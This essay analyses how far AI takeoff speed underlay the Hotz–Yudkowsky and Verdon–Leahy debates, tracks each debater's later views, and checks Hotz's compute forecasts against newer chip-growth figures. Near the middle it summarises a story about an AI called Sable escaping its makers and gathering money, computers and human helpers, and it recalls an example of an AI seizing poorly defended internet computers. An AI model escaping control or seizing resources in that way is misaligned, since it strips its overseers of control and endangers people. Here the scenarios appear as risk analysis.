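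Rivalry could even make things worse. At about 1:00:00, Hotz said that superintelligences would become optimal only through brutal competition, and that otherwise some of them would be idiots. If an AI under that pressure leaves a useful planet alone for sentimental reasons, a less sentimental rival will take the planet and grow stronger.

Hotz's remaining argument was that the AIs would have better things to fight over. He said at 46:50 that his actual worry was that AIs would give people everything they ever wanted, which left Yudkowsky briefly speechless. He expected AIs that wanted resources to take the other planets and surround the sun with solar collectors before they came back for him, since he wasn't the easy target. Patel asked at 1:18:45 why they wouldn't kill him once they had finished. Hotz said it would all be slow and a problem for future generations.

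With that answer, he relied on speed alone. In his scenario, the AIs are hostile and unaligned, and people are safe only until the machines run out of easier material. At his own two-year doubling time, that would take about 60 years, not the thousand he guessed, so some teenagers who watched the debate could live to see the machines return.

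## How far the Verdon–Leahy debate turned on takeoff speed

Verdon and Leahy argued for about 158 minutes and seem to have spent very little of that time on how fast AI would improve. None of the chapter titles in MLStreetTalk's video mentions takeoff, foom or self-improvement. One chapter, titled "AI discussion", starts at 1:07:38 and lasts five minutes, or 3% of the debate. Hotz and Yudkowsky spent 22% of their debate talking explicitly about speed.

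The two men returned to AI near the end. In *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a LessWrong user who took notes while watching places the first direct argument about AI risk at about 2 hours and 40 minutes, in a chapter on existential risks and planning. Adding that whole chapter brings the total to 14 minutes, or 9%. The notes contain no argument about takeoff, though a chapter on another subject could easily include a passing remark.

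In the table, "hidden" again means that the answer depends on takeoff speed, whether or not either man mentioned it.

| Start (video) | Subject | Minutes | Link to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:44 | Opening, and whether to ban any technology | 17 | Independent |
| 25:48 | Leaded gasoline | 8.5 | Hidden |
| 34:06 | A way to destroy the universe | 6 | Independent |
| 40:05 | Dangerous aliens, and tolerance for risk | 4.5 | Independent |
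| 44:35 | Growth against other values, "is" and "ought" | 23 | Independent |
| 1:07:38 | AI | 5 | Unclear |
| 1:12:47 | War and global competition | 3.5 | Hidden |
| 1:16:11 | Open-source F-16 designs | 9.5 | Hidden |
| 1:25:46 | Offence against defence | 8 | Hidden |
| 1:33:58 | Morality and value | 15 | Independent |
| 1:48:43 | What Leahy would do | 7 | Hidden |
| 1:55:45 | Institutions and regulation | 36 | Hidden |
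| 2:31:50 | Competition against regulation | 6 | Hidden |
| 2:37:59 | Existential risks and planning | 9 | Hidden |

The hidden subjects take up 55% of the debate and the independent ones 41%. These shares are rougher than those for the first debate because they are based on chapter titles, which give the subjects but not the arguments. They depend heavily on how the 36 minutes about institutions are classified. If that part was a dispute about whom to trust, which would be much the same at any takeoff speed, the hidden share falls to 33% and the independent share rises to 64%.

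### Bans, leaded petrol and the end of the universe

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Answering yes commits a person to very little, since one sufficiently harmful invention would justify it. Verdon took about ten minutes to respond, by the LessWrong viewer's estimate, and eventually agreed that some bans might be right. He may have hesitated because the next question is who would impose the bans. Machine Learning Street Talk lists over-legislation and centralised control among the dangers he emphasised. Neither that worry nor the principle Leahy wanted him to accept depends on takeoff speed.

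The history of leaded petrol partly supports both men. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors objected almost at once. The US government started to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Leahy can point out that the sellers made money, the drivers got smoother engines and everyone else breathed the lead, so competition gave nobody much reason to stop. Verdon can point out that the ban worked, and that society found and corrected its mistake without having to approve every new fuel in advance.

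But the correction took 73 years. A takeoff of twenty years would count as gradual, yet at the pace of leaded petrol it would end three decades before the government began to act. So a gradual takeoff isn't enough for Verdon's argument. People would also have to notice and fix problems with AI much faster than they did with lead. This is an extra assumption, though it may well hold, since the damage from lead was hard to see and a badly behaved AI can be conspicuous.

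In Leahy's next case, correction was impossible. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't (a "false vacuum"), a bubble of lower-energy space could form, spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Leahy asked whether someone who discovered how to start such a bubble should hide the method.

It is hard to see how anyone could recommend publishing the discovery. The case shows that some knowledge could be too dangerous to share, whether a civilisation reaches it next week or after a thousand years of careful progress. The bubble's speed has nothing to do with takeoff speed. The case is so bad because nobody gets a second try, and slow harms can also be irreversible.

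The viewer found this maddening and wanted the two men to get to the topic. A commenter replied that this was the topic, and compared it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which inventing things is like drawing marbles from an urn, and a black marble destroys the civilisation that draws it. The viewer answered that Leahy couldn't assume AI was a black marble, because that was the point in dispute. This objection seems right, although Leahy had a reason for the order in which he asked his questions.

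Verdon's own hypothetical was about dangerous aliens. He presumably meant that a civilisation that stops growing could be too weak to survive an outside threat, so caution has risks too. That is true, but the size of those risks matters. If hostile aliens had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving each year, a ten-year delay would add at most about one in 100,000 to the danger. A pause that reduced the risk from AI by even a tenth of a percentage point would be well worth that.

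### Fighter jets, rivals and defence

At 1:16:11 Leahy asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be open-sourced, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. The second question was awkward for Verdon because he wants open-source AI to stay close behind the leading companies.

Verdon's side can reasonably answer that blueprints are the cheap part. A jet also takes special alloys, an engine factory, fuel and a trained pilot, and governments have most of these. One commenter on the LessWrong notes similarly argued that a private citizen might get a machine gun, but a large government will have a hundred. His example of a real black marble was a virus that kills many people after a long delay. Its genetic material is cheap to make, while saving each patient takes a lot of skilled labour. Even so, he doubted such a virus would work, since evolution would tend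 to remove whatever caused the delay.

Leahy's best point is that nobody can take back a published design. A blueprint that is harmless today becomes dangerous once machines can build what it describes. In a gradual takeoff, people would see automated factories coming and could become more careful about new releases, although earlier designs would still be public. In a fast takeoff, they might publish a design that became dangerous within months.

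Takeoff speed also matters to the argument about offence and defence. Whether attack is easier than defence depends mostly on the technology, but defences take time to install. Suppose each new kind of attack leaves people exposed for six weeks while they install a defence. If a new attack appears once a year, they are exposed 12% of the time. If one appears every three weeks, they are always exposed, usually to two attacks at once. AI could speed up the defenders' work too, but hospitals, power companies and armies would still be slow to install new defences.

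Verdon also brought up geopolitics. The standard argument is that a country that slows its AI research will lose to one that doesn't, and this argument gets stronger as takeoff gets faster. If AI doubles in capability every two years, a country that stops for one year ends up with AI about 70% as capable as its rival's. If AI doubles every month, the same pause leaves the rival's AI about 4,000 times as capable. Verdon's doubts about a fast takeoff therefore weaken one of the best arguments for his side. A faster takeoff also makes the race more frightening, which gives Leahy a good reason to want every country to stop together.

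### Growth and other values

The longest stretch on a single philosophical question began at 44:35, when the two men argued about whether growth is what matters. Leahy said growth wasn't what he valued, and that he liked things such as puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and suggested that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing up "is" and "ought".

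Viewers disagreed about whether Verdon had made the mistake Leahy objected to. Evolution may explain why people value friendship, but it doesn't follow that they should value it only as far as it helps them grow. Leahy's objection was correct if Verdon meant his remark as a reason to put growth first, but not if he was only explaining why people value friendship.

Leahy kept pushing Verdon's goal of growth to its extreme. *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* called this unfair because the same tactic works against anyone. By that logic, it argued, a person who wants to stop AI should welcome human extinction, which would certainly stop it. A commenter replied that stopping AI is only a means to something else, whereas Verdon had offered growth as the definition of good. The commenter cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise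 for it.

Which of them is right depends on Verdon's position, which was unclear. Mowshowitz complains that Verdon kept alternating between a modest claim and a much stronger one, sometimes insisting that he was making only the modest one. Each debater accused the other of "bait and switch". But Mowshowitz also notes that Verdon admitted at least once that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. Leahy's attack therefore works better against e/acc's slogans than against Verdon's own views.

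The false vacuum came back at about 1:33. Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the vacuum. The LessWrong viewer called this bad faith. A commenter who otherwise thought Leahy had performed very poorly defended the question, because Verdon's writings appeal to a result in physics called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

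P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces entropy equal to ten times k is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The equation also applies to outcomes that kill everybody, so someone who takes his values from it ought to say what he thinks of such outcomes.

The theorem describes what tends to happen, though, and gives nobody a reason to help make it happen. Another commenter asked how anyone would harness the energy from a collapsing vacuum. If nobody could, anyone who wanted long-run growth would have good reason to prevent the collapse.

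Takeoff speed has almost no bearing on this disagreement. Someone who cares about people will object to machines replacing them even if it takes a century, while someone who thinks growth is good regardless of who is growing needn't object however quickly it happens. The disagreement also doesn't divide neatly between the two camps. In the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a commenter relays a friend's argument that utilitarian effective altruists have to accept much the same view, because if they want as much valuable consciousness as possible, they can't treat humanity as special either.

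### Whom to trust

Institutions and regulation took up more time than any other subject, and Leahy was unusually clear about his views on them. In a passage that a commenter quoted from a machine transcript, he says that he talks most about artificial general intelligence but cares mainly about technology in general and who looks after it. Fifty years earlier, he says, he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He doesn't trust present institutions with very powerful technology, although he thinks better ones are possible.

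He cited the Cold War as evidence, saying that on two occasions only one person stood between the world and a nuclear launch. He also compared developing AI to genetically engineering super tigers, which he said people would at least want to talk about first.

Verdon distrusted the same institutions and drew the opposite conclusion. If governments are slow and easily captured, giving them control over AI could make things worse, and a mistake by a central authority affects everyone at once. He preferred many competitors who could adapt. He also defended a person's freedom to build things or to live in the woods without them. Leahy answered that libertarians are like house cats, wholly dependent on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. The comparison was glib, but he had a fair point, because moving to the woods doesn't protect anyone from a global disaster.

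Leahy argued that competition needs limits, and that businesses compete on price and quality because the law stops them from shooting each other. His wording could sound like a threat against Verdon, and even an admirer in the LessWrong comments found it rude. Mowshowitz thought it was a tactical error but clearly not a threat, since Leahy was describing how the state's monopoly on violence makes peaceful competition possible. Verdon's best reply is that limits tend to multiply and that established firms often help write them.

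Takeoff speed matters less to this dispute than it might seem to. Even if both men knew that takeoff would last thirty years, they would still disagree about whether to build an international regulator. Leahy would expect present institutions to waste most of that time, while Verdon would expect competitors to use it well. Astral Codex Ten associates a gradual takeoff with a lack of central control, which would encourage Verdon but would mean to Leahy that nobody could stop the next dangerous technology.

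A three-week takeoff would change more. The competitors Verdon relies on couldn't adapt in that time, and neither could a government that had waited for trouble before writing rules. Only measures already in place would help, so Verdon would lose his main alternative to regulation but still have his reasons to dislike it.

### Rolling the dice

Leahy's most direct argument for worrying about AI came in the last ten minutes or so. He said that if people keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death", though he didn't claim to know exactly what would go wrong or when. He had said earlier that a civilisation that goes as fast as it can might last a hundred years or even a thousand, but not for ever.

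This doesn't require a fast takeoff. A civilisation with a 1% chance of being destroyed each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years.

Leahy called the world "non-ergodic", which means that the average over many players can be a very poor guide to what happens to one player over time. Suppose a civilisation takes a gamble every decade, with a 90% chance of doubling in size and a 10% chance of destruction. After 50 gambles, the average size across many such civilisations is about 6 trillion times the original, but only one in 194 still exists. Someone looking only at average growth would recommend taking every gamble.

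The obvious reply is that technology has been good for people since the Industrial Revolution and nobody has drawn a black marble yet. A commenter thought this was the sensible core of Verdon's position, without what he called the baggage about thermodynamics. He added that technology did so much good partly because governments stopped mine owners from keeping all the benefits while the miners got lung disease. The clean record also can't rule out a 1% risk every year, because a civilisation facing that risk would still have a 13% chance of getting through 200 years unharmed.

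Takeoff speed comes into the argument through the bad faces. Suppose that people make r inventions a year, that each has a small chance p of causing destruction at the start, and that this chance falls by a small fraction d every year as people learn to handle new technology. The chance of surviving for ever is then roughly:

e^(−rp/d)

Suppose there is one invention a year, each invention initially has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance falls by 5% a year as people learn. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then 82%. If AI raises the number of inventions to ten a year while people go on learning at the same pace, it drops to about 13%.

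But people may instead learn from each invention, so that the danger falls by 5% with each one. Ten times as many inventions would then bring ten times as much learning each year, so r cancels out and the chance of survival stays at 82% at any speed. Verdon's trust in adaptation fits this second version. Leahy's distrust of institutions fits the first, since parliaments and treaties change at the same pace however fast inventions arrive. Both kinds of learning exist, and it isn't obvious which matters more for AI. Engineers can fix a fault soon after it appears, but only if they survive it.

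### Was speed a hidden premise?

The LessWrong notes call the dice argument a strawman because people don't have to choose between slowing down now and never slowing down. They could keep reassessing, and slow down to investigate if, for example, an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* hacked its own computer instead. Verdon seemed to agree. He told Leahy that people should improve policy and institutions but that it was "far too early". When Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know, Verdon said only that he didn't think it was now. Leahy objected that Verdon had no plan.

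In the comments, the author said he thought Leahy had assumed AI would advance so quickly that people had to slow it now because they wouldn't have time later. He himself expected AI to improve gradually, leaving plenty of time to stop. He compared acting now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One commenter replied that Mars can currently support nobody, so even a single person would be too many, and that AI companies are sending everyone there without checking for oxygen.

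Another commenter asked him to imagine a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years. Nobody would wait until it was about to hit. This is a good answer, and it doesn't rely on a fast takeoff. The reason to start early is that deflecting a comet takes a long time, and controlling AI might too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs fell. If an agreement on AI took as long, and people waited for an unmistakable warning before starting, even a twenty-year takeoff would be too fast.

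So the viewer was partly right. Leahy's general claim, that a civilisation must learn to control dangerous technology or eventually die of it, applies at any takeoff speed. But his claim that people should restrict AI now assumes that if they waited, AI would become uncontrollable before they could react, and he seems not to have argued for this in the debate. Verdon's claim that it is "far too early" assumes that people could wait and still react in time, and he didn't argue for that either.

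Leahy had left takeoff speed out more or less on purpose. He explained afterwards that he likes to ask conditional questions first, such as whether a person who believed AI was dangerous would agree not to open-source it. He sees no point in arguing about whether AI is dangerous unless the answer is yes, because only then is the danger a crux. How fast AI will improve belongs to that later discussion. He added that the method can use up the available time when someone takes twenty minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

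The method also kept attention on Verdon's beliefs. Mowshowitz thought this was more useful, since people mostly knew Leahy's views. But the discussion of takeoff suffered, because nobody made Leahy defend his expectation that AI might overtake humans in about two years, or asked Verdon how long his exponential took to double.

Verdon has argued about takeoff elsewhere. Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates later released his debate with Verdon and other e/acc supporters on the social network X. The first two chapters, "Litigating FOOM" and one on defining the feedback loop, take nearly eleven minutes.

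## Whether any speaker changed how he framed takeoff

A speaker who stops talking about foom may have stopped believing in it. He may also believe in it as firmly as ever but think something else matters more, or have noticed that audiences stop listening when he brings it up. These explanations look much alike from outside, and the best way to tell them apart is to see how he answers when someone asks him directly.

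By that test, Yudkowsky changed an important belief about takeoff two years before he met Hotz, and Hotz seems to have done so three years after their debate. Leahy mainly changed his emphasis, and there is no good evidence that Verdon changed his view.

### What Yudkowsky argued in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps its best improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought that such loops of improvement were common but usually ran out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

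His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better than Engelbart.

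Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly more productive but doesn't change his brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the mind doing the redesigning. Yudkowsky thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart, who invented the mouse, had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AIs would build up an advantage any faster than people with tools.

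Self-improvement was Yudkowsky's main reason in 2008 to expect a fast takeoff, which he thought made a single winner likely. One of his examples was an AI that seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

But even then Yudkowsky treated the winner's goals as a separate question. When Hanson called a post "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky complained that its real subject was local versus global takeoff. He pointed out that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it had the right values. In his later argument from the gap, he keeps this distinction but doesn't rely on there being a single winner, because he expects several superintelligences to cooperate.

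### What he changed his mind about

By 2021, Yudkowsky no longer thought AI needed self-improvement to reach human level or go somewhat beyond it. In a written discussion published that November, he said he had underestimated how far simple systems would get with more computing power, and that AI could therefore gain ability fast "well before anything like a FOOM started". He also found it more plausible than before that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

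Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had changed his mind. He had told Hanson that fast progress would depend on self-improvement and a few other tricks, and he now called the progress without them a weird surprise. This didn't reassure him, because he still expected a foom after the waiting period and wasn't sure the wait would help anyone.

Yudkowsky also said that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued against Hanson. That seems only half right. Simple methods did turn out to be very powerful. But *Foom & Doom 1* describes the older scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The systems that surprised Yudkowsky improved because companies spent more and more on chips. They need far more chips than a basement could hold,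 and outsiders can see companies buying them.

Many people had taken the old argument about recursive self-improvement as a prediction of "seed AI", a program that somebody designs from the start to rewrite itself. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, explained that he had given up this picture of how the first powerful AI would arise. He still thought recursive self-improvement was a correct argument for the conclusion he considered important, that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve until it leaves humans far behind.

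### What he stopped bringing up

Yudkowsky told Hotz in 2023 that he had stopped bringing up self-rewriting AI because it was hard to believe and his conclusion didn't depend on it. The change was tactical, since he still refused to rule out foom.

The tactic makes sense if the argument from the gap works by itself, but listeners never hear his reasons for expecting a fast rise, so they can't judge them.

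In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim is about what people build, so it could be true even if takeoff is slow. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and gathers money, computers and human helpers before it becomes superintelligent. Sable holds off on making itself smarter because a smarter successor might not want the same things. Yudkowsky had raised nearly the same possibility with Hotz and called it unlikely.

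The delay in this illustrative story fits what he had come to believe by 2021, that AI could spend some time above human level before a foom. It is also very different from the 2008 definition, in which "fast" meant weeks or hours. But the story isn't a forecast, so it doesn't prove that he now expects such a delay, and there is no good evidence that he has since stopped expecting a foom.

### Hotz before and after the debate

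Hotz sounded closer to Yudkowsky about six weeks before their debate than during it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023, Fridman asked Hotz whether he agreed that AI will almost surely kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason," Hotz replied. A few minutes later he narrowed his answer, saying that AI would kill everything people now call society but that the species would survive, because killing all humans is incredibly hard.

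His reasons had little to do with takeoff speed. He thought nuclear weapons hadn't killed everyone because they are hard to use for gain, since the winner gets an irradiated pile of rubble. He expected people to use AI because it lets them dominate and manipulate others without destroying what they want to capture. His example was an endless feed of AI-generated videos that nobody can look away from. He said "you're done" once "a hundred humanities" of intelligence are producing it.

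By the count of computing power that Hotz published in August, this danger was remote. Machines would need sixteen doublings to match humanity's total computing power and another 6.6 to reach a hundred times that. At four years per doubling, that takes until about 2115. An irresistible video feed probably needs much less computing power than he suggested, though he may have meant to warn people about the next century. If the feed does need less, the date when machines match humanity's total isn't a good guide to when they become dangerous, even by Hotz's own account of the danger.

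He also told Fridman in June that people would build superintelligence before they built robust machines. A bird can survive and reproduce in the wild, but a robot needs a chip factory, so he thought that AIs would probably die out if they brought down civilisation, and that some people would outlive them. In the debate, Hotz used the chip factory to argue against self-replicating robots instead.

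For the debate, Hotz planned to argue against a foom within ten years. This looks like a change of tactic, because he was attacking the scenario he associated with Yudkowsky instead of explaining his own fears. He mentioned those briefly, saying his actual worry was AIs giving people everything they ever wanted.

Hotz may have held back another argument. According to a tweet that a commenter shared on *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate*, Hotz said on a livestream that the real reason the doomers won't win is that God is real, and that he wouldn't bring this up in the debate. Another commenter couldn't tell whether the claim was serious. A tweet about a livestream is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, no argument about doubling times would have changed Hotz's conclusion much.

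By the following day, Hotz had moved the crux of his disagreement with Yudkowsky from speed to whether AIs would be inscrutable and whether they could cooperate. He introduced the new crux on his blog, geohot, where he warned that he was "spitballing" and was glad to have reached an empirical disagreement. But he hadn't changed his forecast, since he set out the sixteen doublings in the same post. The shift is understandable, because Yudkowsky had kept telling him during their 90-minute debate that their disagreement wasn't about foom.

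### Hotz in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Hotz was still describing AI as a tool for programmers. When djcas9 shared Hotz's latest post on a programming forum under the title *AI Coding*, one reader picked out the line that the best model of a programming AI is a compiler. A compiler can save programmers a lot of work by translating their instructions into code that a machine can run, but they don't expect it to decide what to write next.

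He seemed no more impressed the following March. Weekly Digest's *Every minute you aren't running 69 agents, you are falling behind* (2026) quotes his view that AI is "simply the continuation of the exponential of progress" and not a magical game changer. This view is close to what Verdon told Fridman in 2023 and to Hotz's own prediction of a slow, predictable rise.

The same month, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026), Hotz argued that humanity has been improving itself recursively for centuries. He also mocked the idea of a moment when AI becomes general, imagining researchers who change a random seed (the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices) from 42 to 137 and then announce they have built AGI.

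Hotz had granted in 2023 that recursive self-improvement was possible, so calling it ordinary was a new emphasis. It brought him close to Hanson's 2008 position that tools have always helped people make better tools. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson applies to Hotz too. For centuries, the loop has run through human brains that hardly changed, and each round has taken years of human work. That loop never exploded, but this is only modest evidence about one in which software does the thinking and can be replaced by better software within a day.

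Hotz's business plans were consistent with these opinions, though TBPN Digest saw a tension between them. He was raising $20 million, partly to buy a building in Oregon and fill it with computers that run AI models for paying customers, on the assumption that demand was about to soar. The steady exponential growth he had been predicting since 2023 would be enough to supply those customers.

Hotz's tone hardened in June, when he published a post called "The Doom Justifies the Valuation", which FeedBagel's *A critical rant on Berkeley's AI culture and tech scene* quotes in part. He called the AI scene around San Francisco a cult of "atheistic hedonists" who need doom to be true to justify their life choices, and described their belief as a mind virus.

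Readers on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, argued about whether AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI to raise their valuations. One wrote that everyone he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely believed in the threat. Another asked why a company would exaggerate a danger when doing so could bring export controls. Others answered that frightening the public attracts investors and might persuade governments to ban cheaper competitors. One reader pointed out that Hotz was positive about some AI news and objected only to the predictions of doom.

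Even if Hotz is right about people's motives, those motives aren't evidence about how fast AI will improve, since an investor can profit from a true prediction. In 2023 he gave Yudkowsky arguments about search, chips and doubling times, all of which could be checked. His case got weaker when he switched to attacking the motives of people who believe in doom.

Hotz gave the clearest sign of a changed belief a month later, in his July 2026 post *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, where he compared the potential of far better software to a powder keg. In 2023 he had left better algorithms out of his sixteen doublings and told Leahy that a million-fold improvement would shock him.

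If a large gain in efficiency is waiting to be found, AI could improve greatly and suddenly without any new chips. This is the route to a fast takeoff that Leahy had described to Hotz. Hotz hasn't come to believe in foom, though, and in 2026 he was still pointing out how long chips take to make. He seems to have changed his mind about software and about how capable AI already is, but not about how quickly the physical world can change.

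### Verdon after the debate

Machine Learning Street Talk also released interviews from the day of the Verdon–Leahy debate, ending with an additional conversation with Verdon. The listed topics include agency, institutions, unequal access to AI, and life as a process that "rides entropy", but not takeoff or self-improvement. Another listed topic is the idea that the first AGI will be a messy mixture of components. That fits a gradual takeoff fairly well, because engineers can improve such a system one part at a time, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump, since the last missing part could make all the others much more useful.

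Verdon's manner changed more visibly than his opinions. He soon dropped the restraint he had shown in the debate and went back to attacking his opponents online. People who knew him only from those attacks would hardly have known that he had made concessions to Leahy.

None of this bears on takeoff speed. There is no good evidence that Verdon has abandoned the view he gave Fridman in 2023 that progress will be one big exponential. There is also no good evidence that he has ever said how long that progress takes to double, or that faster progress in AI has changed his answer to Leahy that it was "far too early" to restrict AI.

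### Leahy and the ban on superintelligence

In late 2024, Leahy was talking more about who was building AI than about how fast it would take off. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, he sorted the people in the race into five groups. Utopians want to build AGI first because they think they are the good guys, big technology companies want power, and opportunists want money. Accelerationists think technology can't be bad, and "zealots" want AI to replace humanity. When Verdon agreed that some technologies might deserve a ban, he didn't quite fit Leahy's definition of an accelerationist.

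Leahy's main argument was that anyone who worries enough about AGI to stop building it drops out of the race, leaving the people who worry least. That would happen whether takeoff lasted a month or thirty years. He concluded that no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future. He said that the decision about whether humanity should ever build it belonged to everyone, and that he had no right to make it for them.

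Self-improvement had become more prominent in Leahy's argument by 2026. He led Conjecture until that year, then became US director of ControlAI, a Washington group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he proposed making it a crime to try to build superintelligence, as it is to try to build a nuclear bomb. He also wanted governments to regulate the steps that lead to it, and one of the most important was AI that builds better AI. "Things can go real quick when that happens," he said.

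The cap on training Leahy wanted in 2023 would catch a company that builds an enormous model, but might miss one whose AI finds a much more efficient method. Regulating AI that does AI research is aimed at the second case. But in June 2023 Leahy had named self-improving software as one of two possible routes to takeoff, so he was giving more weight to something he already believed. "Real quick" is also vaguer than the two years he suggested then, and is no reason to think his estimate has changed.

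The ban doesn't depend on takeoff speed. ControlAI took its definition of superintelligence from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Leahy describes it, the term covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government, so the definition is based on the size of the gap between AI and human capabilities. When his interviewer asked where the line was, Leahy said nobody knows. He compared AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the only safe choices are to crawl or to stop.

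Leahy's comparison to a driver approaching a cliff in fog assumes a sudden change, like the jump he saw between chimps and humans. Someone who expects a smooth rise, as Verdon does, would probably replace the cliff with a gradually steepening hill, where the driver can feel the road tilt and brake in time.

Leahy seems to have changed his mind about how long alignment would take. He told Hotz in 2023 that a group of smart people might solve it in ten years. In 2026 he said that "maybe" superintelligence could be controlled if the greatest mathematicians, scientists and philosophers worked on the problem for three generations. He may have been speaking loosely, but the difference greatly affects how much his case depends on takeoff speed. Three generations is about 75 years, which is longer than even Hotz's original estimate of 65 years for machines to match humanity's computing power.

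Leahy had also become more pessimistic about warnings. His interviewer, Joel Beasley, thought governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11. Leahy replied that there was already a warning about every two months and nothing had happened. He expected the decisive warning never to come, or to come too late. He argued that in politics 99% of the work comes before the event that seems to change everything, citing the decades of organising behind the American civil rights movement. In the Verdon debate he had asked how anyone would know that the right time to act had come. In 2026 he answered that the bill should be written before anybody knows.

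## What evidence since the debates says about the disputed claims

Most of the claims that can be checked so far are Hotz's, because he gave numbers and dates, which also makes him the easiest of the four debaters to prove wrong. Verdon never gave a doubling time, so no measurement can prove him wrong about it, but he deserves no credit for that.

### Hotz's four-year doubling

Hotz estimated that the world's computing capacity doubles every four years, so machines would match humanity's total in the late 2080s, after sixteen doublings. The research group Epoch AI now has much better figures. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, sixteen doublings would take nine and a half years instead of 65.

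That comparison is a little unfair to Hotz, because his 2 zettaflops covered every machine in the world, and laptops and phones multiply far more slowly. It is safer to count AI chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported a stock of AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at the precision Hotz used, so the total is about 15 zettaflops. On Hotz's schedule, all the world's machines together should have had about 3 zettaflops by then.

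Growth has slowed since the boom of 2023, though. The capacity that companies add each quarter was growing about sixfold a year then, but since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it, so a doubling time of nine months is probably a better guess for the next few years than seven.

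| Starting capacity | Doubling time | Years needed | Machines match humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 zettaflops, August 2023 | 4 years (Hotz) | 65 | late 2080s |
| 2 zettaflops, August 2023 | 7 months | 9.5 | early 2033 |
| 15 zettaflops, January 2026 | 7 months | 7.8 | late 2033 |
| 15 zettaflops, January 2026 | 9 months | 10.1 | early 2036 |

Hotz's own method, with current figures, brings the date forward by about half a century.

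The new dates are doubtful too. The 15 million H100 equivalents reported by The Decoder draw more than 10 gigawatts. Matching humanity would take over 10,000 times as many, which at the same efficiency would need about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's total energy use. Even if chips became 30 times as efficient, they would need about as much electricity as the world now generates. The trend will probably break before then, and Hotz was right to stress how little energy a brain uses.

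A nearer milestone requires less extrapolation. At Hotz's pace, machines would equal about 11 million people by 2050. By his measure, 15 zettaflops already equals 750,000 people, so 11 million is less than four doublings away and would arrive around the end of 2028.

Counting operations may also understate the growth, because newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

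The hardware evidence is therefore strongly against Hotz's number, but it bears more on timelines than on takeoff speed. Even at 3.3-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in chips takes almost six years. A takeoff lasting days to months can't come from building more chips, so Hotz's doubts about a foom on hardware alone still look sound. Such a takeoff would have to come mostly from software.

### The algorithms he left out

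Hotz counted operations but ignored improvements in how much each one achieves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six every year.

They began by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability for 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then needed to know how much capability extra computation buys. For this they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ in how much computation went into them. Their equation is:

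C = k log F + b

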